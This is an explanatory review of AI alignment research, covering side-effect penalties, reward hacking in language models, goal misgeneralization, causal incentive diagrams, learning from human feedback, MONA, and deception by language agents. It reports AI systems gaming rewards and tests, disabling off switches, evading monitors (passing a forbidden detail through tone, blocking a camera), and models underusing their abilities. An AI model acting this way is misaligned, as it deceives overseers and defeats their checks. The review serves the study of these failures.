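The choice of baseline can create new problems. Using the agent's starting state, the obvious choice, can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can never return to a state in which the sushi exists. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalized the agent for this loss, so the agent took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

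Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second world, a vase is heading for the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Some versions of the penalty still applied after the rescue because the vase would have broken in the baseline, so the agent collected its 50 points and put the vase back on the belt. The simplest version of relative reachability avoided this because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty.

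Krakovna and colleagues settled on a stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. Each action then incurs a penalty once, when the agent takes it. To catch delayed damage, such as from putting a vase on the belt, the method also runs the actual state and the baseline state forward with the agent idle and compares the results. Relative reachability with this baseline produced the desired behavior in the sushi, vase and box worlds.

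The method had considerable help in these tests. The agent had a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden performance score, and a designer outside a toy world would not have that score.

The paper describes several problems that remain unsolved. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. In a test with an off switch, when the baseline was inaction from the start, the versions that penalized only lost options didn't stop the agent from disabling the switch. Versions that penalized any change,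 including new options, prevented this but could also discourage useful improvements.

The formula also undervalues repeated damage. If a room contains many vases, breaking one rules out half of all the combinations of whole and broken vases, ignoring the agent's position. Breaking a second rules out only another quarter, and breaking the tenth rules out less than a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

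### Reward hacking in language models

Readers can reasonably doubt how much experiments in toy worlds prove, because the researchers deliberately built in the loopholes and the agents were small networks with no information about what anyone intended. A language model can read instructions and has learned a lot about what people usually want, so it might not make the same mistakes.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that agents can understand a task and still cheat. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the code scoring their work or tampered with the task's setup. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users wouldn't want it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to find an existing answer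 instead of working one out, mostly on hard problems. These cases weaken the complaint that the gridworlds are unfair, because these agents knew what people meant.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested the objection by turning the gridworlds into text and giving them to language models. In the boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, much as A2C and Rainbow had in 2017. GPT-5-mini described this movement in its written reasoning but continued anyway. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, completed its laps. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 but a hidden score of only 3.4.

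These results alone don't prove that the models were gaming the reward, because the prompts didn't state the goal. When the researchers told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, so part of the original failure was confusion about the task. Good scores could also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in the off-switch world only because it mistook the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it.

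The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. Before training, these models scored poorly but showed no such gap between the visible and hidden scores. In the boat race, the two largest learned to shuttle back and forth, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and a more precise way of assigning credit to individual steps didn't solve the problem in the researchers' tests.

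Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to poor exploration. They say the models find a rewarding habit so quickly that they never discover the safe alternative. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the absent supervisor world the shortcut earns more visible reward when nobody is watching, so an agent that had explored every route would still take it.

The experiments also partly support the argument that robustness problems, unlike specification problems, tend to correct themselves. All four of the large models Çağatan and Zhao tested nearly reached the maximum score in the island and whisky worlds without any training. They did badly when the lava moved, but training on the reward largely fixed this in the smaller models. Training was less reliable on the island, where most of the smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal.

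## Can an agent's real goals and incentives be worked out?

### The wrong partner

The vacuum cleaner that drives to the right-hand end of the corridor instead of to the dirt was an invented example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues looked for real examples. The reward is correct in these cases, so a designer can't fix the problem by finding and closing a loophole in it, as they might with a faulty reward.

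In the paper's main experiment, an agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape with colored spheres. It gains points for visiting the spheres in the correct order, which it doesn't know in advance, and loses points for entering a wrong one. During training, it is joined by a bot that always visits them in the correct order. The agent learned to stay close to the bot and scored well.

The researchers then swapped in a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and kept losing points, even though it could observe the penalties, as Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) note in DeepMind's blog post on the work, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. An agent with the intended goal would have followed the bot at first, noticed a penalty, and explored to find the right order. But following its partner had earned the agent full reward throughout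 training, so it had not learned to do otherwise.

For comparison, the researchers also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place, which is an ordinary failure of skill. The agent with the bad partner navigated well, so the researchers describe it as having a wrong goal.

Language models can fail in the same way. The researchers gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, examples of an assistant asking the user for the value of each unknown in a sum such as x + y − 3, then working out the answer. Every example had two unknowns. When a sum had none, Gopher still asked a pointless question, such as what 6 was.

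More varied training would help in both cases. A few bad partners during training would have made blind following a poor strategy, but designers have to think of such variation in advance. The examples don't show how often goals misgeneralize, because researchers sought them out. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 unfamiliar environments each, and offers a method for predicting their behavior from their training. The predictions fit the data well, so the goal an agent ends up with is at least partly predictable.

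### What a recommender gains by changing its users

Tom Everitt, a DeepMind researcher, and his collaborators instead asked what an objective gives an agent an incentive to do. Designers can study this question before they train anything. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proposed using a diagram of the decision problem to answer it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Agent Incentives* and proved when it works.

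A causal influence diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility (what it is trained to maximize), and others for the relevant facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent has that information when it chooses. For a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks, the arrows are:

- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts
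- original opinions → later opinions
- posts → later opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user, without making the user's opinions more extreme to get clicks more easily. To check whether the system has an incentive to make opinions more extreme, they look for a path from the decision through the user's opinions to the utility. The third line is such a path. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow runs from the posts to them, so the system can't gain by trying to control them.

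Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. It exists for a variable X if, for some choice d and under every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the utility, o is what the agent observes, and X_d is the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U(X_d) is the utility if X took that value and everything else stayed as it was.

Suppose a group of users, with their current opinions, would click 50 times on a balanced feed and 40 times on an angry one. The balanced feed doesn't change their opinions, but the angry feed makes them angry, and angry users click on it 70 times. A system rewarded for clicks therefore chooses the angry feed. If the users saw that feed but had the opinions they would have had after the balanced one, clicks would fall from 70 to 40. The two sides of the formula therefore differ, and the system gains 30 clicks by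 changing people's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what the original user would have clicked on. The balanced feed then scores higher, 50 to 40. In the new diagram, no path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the utility, so the system no longer has an incentive to change opinions. It might still change them by accident, since the definition of an incentive excludes side effects.

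The same paper defines a response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to a given variable. This is desirable when the variable is an off switch but undesirable when it is an applicant's race. In the paper's example, a university predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, so the best predictor responds to race even though race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive.

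Under the path test, some choice of numbers will create a control incentive if and only if there is a path. But the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and the analysis depends on drawing the arrows correctly.

### What counts as an agent

A year later, in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022), Everitt and a new group of co-authors found a problem with the recommender diagram. They wanted to derive such diagrams from experiments instead of relying on the modeler's judgment, so they needed a definition of an agent that didn't assume in advance which parts of a system make decisions. They defined an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

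Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn about the change. The mouse starts going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe also produces a definite outcome, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

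In further experiments, the mouse also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. But it stops responding to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position matters only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm and proved that it recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions.

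By this definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with its design process is. The thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The same usually applies to reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy, whose weights are fixed, does not. A language model is harder to classify because its weights are also fixed, yet it may change its plan if a user tells it that an action now has a different effect.

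When Kenton and colleagues applied the method to the redesigned recommender, the result depended on how the click predictor was built. Developers commonly train such predictors on records of past users. If those users had already become angry from seeing angry feeds, the predictor gives angry feeds 70 clicks, and the system chooses the angry feed again. The 2021 paper said that the predictor must not include the effect of changed opinions, but its diagram did not show whether the predictor included it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that designers can trust the path test only if the rules governing everything except the decisions stay fixed when other parts of the system change.

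Their own method also has demanding requirements. The experimenter must choose the variables, be able to change how each one works, and make sure the agent knows about every change. The agent must then respond optimally. The algorithm also mistakes two agents with the same objective, such as a robot and the person it helps, for a single agent.

### Competence requires a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues later proved, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that an outsider can extract those predictions by watching the agent's choices.

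A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. It accepts goals made up of steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

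|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works 80 percent of the time, and an agent achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.2) on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of how often the action works is off by at most √(0.32/80), or about 0.06. The same bound holds for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate if it can handle goals of up to 801 steps. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model of its environment if its goals are long enough.

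In the proof, an outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, and the outsider wants to know how often "move forward" works. The outsider gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: succeed at most r times in ten tries, or succeed more than r times in ten tries. The robot has to commit to one of them, and its actions show which. If the move works 80 percent of the time and r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so a good agent chooses it. When r rises to 8, "at most 8" is the better bet, at 0.62. The switch at 8 out of 10 shows that the robot acts as if the probability were about 0.8. More tries give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state and action gives the whole model.

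A second theorem shows why the goals need several steps. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs to know which action is best, but not by how much, so it can behave optimally without its policy revealing anything about the exact probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at the rate the theorem predicts for a competent agent.

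An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. It shows that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned what causes what. Adapting to them takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

### Measuring how hard a language model tries

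The team has also run experiments on real models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best is fully goal-directed, while a strong one that cuts corners is not. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score).

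If random choices build a tower 15 centimeters high on average, and a model has the skills to reach 17 centimeters but reaches 16.5, its goal-directedness is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

It is difficult to find out what a model is capable of, so the researchers split each task into parts and tested the model on each part alone. In one task, the model gets up to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 percent. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task by a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

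Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which arrangement to build.

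The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat, but the score was still far below what the model's abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered the score.

The team measures low effort, but its concern is strongly goal-directed systems, because only those will use harmful means to reach a distant goal. The researchers acknowledge that developers could also use the measure to train systems to be more goal-directed.

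The results are limited because all the tasks involve blocks and the eight models are now old. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies. A model might also take few measurements because its developers trained it to be brief, in which case it is pursuing another goal rather than making too little effort. The test measures effort only toward the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect a hidden one.

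In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers varied the tasks they gave a language model agent. They also looked for information about the agent's goal using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the behavioral tests, the agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant features that looked like goals influenced its behavior.

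### From ideal agents to deployed ones

The world-model theorem is further from practical use than its title suggests. An AI agent working on a company's software sees only part of the system, which changes as other people use it, and nobody could list all its states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the requirements that the agent see everything and never act at random, and shows that less general agents also reveal a model of their environment. The result therefore depends less on convenient assumptions, but questioning a large model about every state and action is still impractical.

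The guarantee is also weakest for rare events. For the same agent as before (δ = 0.2, n = 101), the error bound on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is about 0.005, five times the probability. The agent's world model could omit a rare accident entirely and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

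A more basic limit is that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. The outsider sets the goal and learns what the agent knows about the world, assuming the agent is really trying to achieve it. Inferring an unknown goal is a different problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and it generally requires watching the agent in several environments. In the sphere experiment, for example, only the second partner revealed what the agent had learned. Even then, predictions are limited, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what anyone can predict about an agent's actions in a new setting from its past behavior alone, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

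Influence diagrams are easier to apply, because designers know what they are rewarding and can often draw the arrows from the design. But the analysis assumes the agent is optimal for the stated objective. A diagram of the sphere game would show an incentive to visit the spheres in the right order and no incentive to follow a bad partner. Designers can therefore use these diagrams to find a bad objective, but not to tell whether an agent trained on a good objective has learned to pursue something else.

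Shah and Farquhar write that the team's causal researchers now focus on what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They hope to combine the theorems and the tests of language models into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability", with practical tools for AI agents.

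## Can an agent learn what people want from their feedback?

### A reward learned from comparisons

An influence diagram can show a designer that an objective is bad, but the designer still has to write a better one, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Few people could write the formula needed to compute its reward from sensor readings, but almost anyone could watch two attempts and say which went better.

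The method, from the team's collaboration with OpenAI, learns the reward from people's judgments of what the agent does. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behavior, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that the two can't be compared. A reward model keeps adjusting to fit all the answers so far. Meanwhile, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards from that model.

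To get from comparisons to rewards, the researchers assume that people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B, and R_A and R_B are the sums of the rewards the model assigns to the steps in each clip. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how likely each is to win.

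Suppose the model currently gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then

P(A ≻ B) = e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and training moves the two totals slightly further apart. If the person picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training pushes A's total down and B's total up. The size of the push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected clip, so picking B changes the totals almost three times as strongly as picking A.

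The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to both would leave it at 0.73. For this reason, the researchers rescaled the rewards before giving them to the agent. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 0.71 and limits how much a single mistake can distort the model.

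### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to check its progress. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison.

In the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The agent made substantial progress in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than an agent of the same kind trained on the real score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, but the contractors gave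 it credit for getting closer to one.

People judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing, so cheaper feedback would no longer have saved much.

The backflip was a harder test because nobody had a reward function for it. A simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the trick after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. However, the researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the contractors' results are stronger evidence that an untrained person could teach something new.

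When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

### What agents did to a frozen reward model

An agent that learns from comparisons may never do anything worth preferring if it starts out acting at random, and each comparison gives it very little information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed both problems by adding recordings of an expert player. The agent first imitated the expert and then improved through comparisons, up to 6,800 per game.

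This combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, agents without demonstrations made no progress. The agent also outplayed the expert in Pong and Enduro, although the expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

In most of these experiments, a program answered the comparisons by looking up the true game score. Feedback from real people worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. People mislabeled between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs. They also tried to coach the agent, so a reward model can fit a person's answers and still train the agent to do the wrong task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't punish dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong, the annotator cared more about hitting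 the ball than about scoring.

The researchers then took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This didn't significantly improve the results in any game, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found behavior that the model wrongly rated highly, and its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed. One weakness was that the models tended to be accurate over long stretches of play but less so from moment to moment. In some games, an agent could exploit a reward that came at the wrong time.

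Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Agents in the normal setup sometimes found loopholes too, but people then saw clips of the new behavior and rated it lower. Correcting hacks this way depends on the annotator recognizing them, which is easy enough in Atari games, for example when a character runs in circles.

Language models have the same problem. Training a model too hard against a learned reward makes its answers worse in people's judgment, according to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), and each further round of feedback reduces the damage by less than the one before.

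### Assistants that help judge the next agent

Nobody can judge a 300-page novel or a company's computer network from a two-second clip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues described how the method might extend to such tasks. They hoped that a learned reward would solve all specification problems at once, including side effects and off switches, because people can object to a broken vase without defining a side effect.

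The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks had already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed route is quick. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, which a person can usually check more easily than produce.

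If the second assumption holds, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves. Recursive reward modeling is a proposal for extending this to tasks that people can't judge alone. A person first trains an agent, A₁, on a task simple enough to judge without help. A₁ then helps the person judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on.

The paper's main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be too slow, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Ordinary reward modeling is enough to train the assistants, because most educated people could do each of these jobs. The paper compares this to a company in which each manager evaluates only a few employees and the owner evaluates the managers.

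The scheme requires each assistant's job to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge. Together, the assistants must also cover everything that matters, because the new agent can do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues didn't know whether mistakes would accumulate over generations. For example, if each generation preserved 95 percent of what people intended and nothing corrected the losses, only about 60 percent would remain after ten generations. The researchers hoped the process would correct itself if several assistants checked one another, or if assistants were trained to look for errors.

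They also listed five obstacles to reward modeling in general, with possible remedies for each.

| Obstacle | What could go wrong | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People can't afford to judge enough examples to make the reward model accurate. | Learn from existing films and prose, which contain a lot of information about human intentions. |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model gives meaningless rewards in situations unlike those that people judged. | Have the model estimate its own uncertainty, so that the agent can ask a person or act cautiously. |
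| Reward hacking | The agent exploits an error in the reward model or tampers with the process that computes the reward. | Keep collecting feedback throughout training. |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does something that nobody can allow even once, such as injuring a bystander. | Block dangerous actions outright instead of only penalizing them. |
| Reward-result gap | The reward model is correct, but the agent doesn't learn to do what it rewards. | Tailor the rewards to the agent's particular weaknesses. |

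"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes reward hacking as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. The paper explicitly presents its agenda as a set of research questions, not as a plan that would produce aligned agents if carried out. It covers one agent with one user and leaves aside whose preferences should count when people disagree.

### One part became standard

The basic method spread far beyond games, and developers now routinely use human judgments to train language models, as DeepMind did with its chatbot Sparrow. But usually a person compares finished answers, much as the contractors compared clips in 2017. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists recursive reward modeling as a possible response to a future in which people can't understand what models produce.

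Researchers have mostly tested a single step of the proposed chain, the one where a model helps a person judge another model's work. The review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that critiques written by models have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the models sometimes invent problems. It also describes experiments in which four kinds of oversight all succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the benefit of pairing people with AI depends heavily on the task.

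Nobody has shown a long chain of agents, each helping to train the next, on work as broad as writing novels or running a research project. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares this approach with debate and with reward models that score each step of a model's reasoning, and concludes that it is too early to rank the three. Scoring steps has worked well in mathematics, where people can often check each step, but an agent's everyday work rarely divides into such clear steps. Shah and Farquhar write that the DeepMind team now puts most of its oversight effort into debate.

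### Training one step at a time

Helping people judge better may not be enough if agents eventually find strategies that people can't follow even with help. In January 2025 the team proposed limiting what an agent has an incentive to learn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks, such as flattering a user, from multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later reward. Multi-step hacks are usually harder to spot because each step can look harmless and an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

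The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors the action that maximizes

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T],

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and the second term is the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces that second term:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing what follows. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

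Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning up to 1 point for each step. Easy tests and thorough tests are both correct and earn 0.9, but the agent's program will pass all of the easy tests and only 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds up both steps, so easy tests score 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, thorough tests score 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, and the agent learns to write easy tests. MONA ignores the second step when it trains the first, which leaves the two kinds tied at 0.9. If the overseer then adds 0.2 for thorough tests because they are likely to be more useful, they score 1.1 and the agent learns to write them, even if the overseer hasn't noticed that the agent could cheat.

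Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this with the influence diagrams that Everitt's group had developed. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its immediate reward, the approval, and the state that both depend on, but nothing after that. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent still has an obvious incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

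### Three experiments with MONA

The researchers built three settings in which they expected ordinary training to go wrong, and gave both methods the same feedback. The first setting resembled the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Gemini then earned reward for code that passed its own tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

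With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as a set whose correct answers were all the same. It scored well on these but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, a model summarized invented loan applications and then made decisions from its own summaries. The researchers made one personal detail a perfect predictor of the right answer, while the legitimate financial information predicted it only 70 percent of the time. The model was supposed to leave the detail out of its summaries, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the detail through tone, describing the same finances more or less favorably, and the monitor almost never flagged this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

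Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, since both select for whatever survives. But the loan experiment doesn't show that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning the detail, and it still passed the information on through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it openly before this training.

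The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the run when it detects a box. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both in for two points. The MONA agent pushed in one box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analyzed the data that the team released from a neural network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs and the MONA agent in none.

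These successes depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let an unchanging copy of the model finish each application and used its result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to slip the detail past that copy too, so the hack returned even though training still covered only one step. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good beforehand, because approval based on results restores the incentive to manipulate those results. Approval from a prediction market could have the same problem, since traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid accordingly.

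In the grid experiment, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved correctly, which a developer wouldn't have for a new task. Heath tried replacing it with approval from a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for the original. It mostly failed to finish the task. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps, while the researchers had used about a million, so the poor result may come from too little training rather than the learned approval.

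### What short-sighted training costs

MONA gives up some reward almost by definition, because it doesn't maximize the total. In the programming and loan experiments this was no loss, since the extra reward came from cheating. The loss would matter more in tasks where a surprising strategy is also a good one, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which an overseer would probably not have approved. The experiments can't show how often MONA would rule out useful discoveries like this, because their settings were designed to contain a hack.

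An agent trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval reflected perfect foresight, the agent would do as well as any agent could. In the grid world, even quite inaccurate approval worked when training counted rewards a few steps ahead, but counting them too far ahead brought the cheating back.

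MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer, so the researchers had to penalize long programs to discourage this. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a very capable system. Even without an incentive for multi-step hacks, an agent might stumble on one whose every step looks sensible, or pursue a goal it picked up elsewhere in training.

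Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still catch and correct reward hacking, and recommended better monitoring first. Later that year, METR documented cheating by leading models. This partly fits the advice, since people did detect the cheating, but it also shows that reward hacking had already become a practical problem.

The 2018 agenda had set a stricter condition, that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. MONA doesn't meet that condition. In their 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues write that only more experiments can show whether such methods can compete with ordinary training.

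## How did alignment research move from game-playing agents to language models?

### Risks from systems that only write

Most early alignment research, including DeepMind's gridworlds, was about agents that move around and act on their surroundings. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, March 2021) turned to systems whose only action is to write text. Researchers had studied these systems less, perhaps because a system that only writes seemed unable to do much harm.

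Kenton and colleagues argued for studying language models because the models were improving quickly and companies can usually release software sooner than robots. They also thought text systems looked like a good place for safety research to start, because these systems have fewer ways to affect the world. Text systems can also explain themselves in words, though designers would still have to give them an incentive to do so truthfully.

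The paper described four kinds of failure that designers' mistakes could cause, including deception. It defined deception as a message or silence that leads a person to respond as though something false were true, when that response benefits the system, for example by raising its reward. The definition doesn't require intent, which nobody knew how to detect in an AI system. A false statement that doesn't benefit the system counts as an error. Designers can't eliminate every error, but they can change which responses benefit the system.

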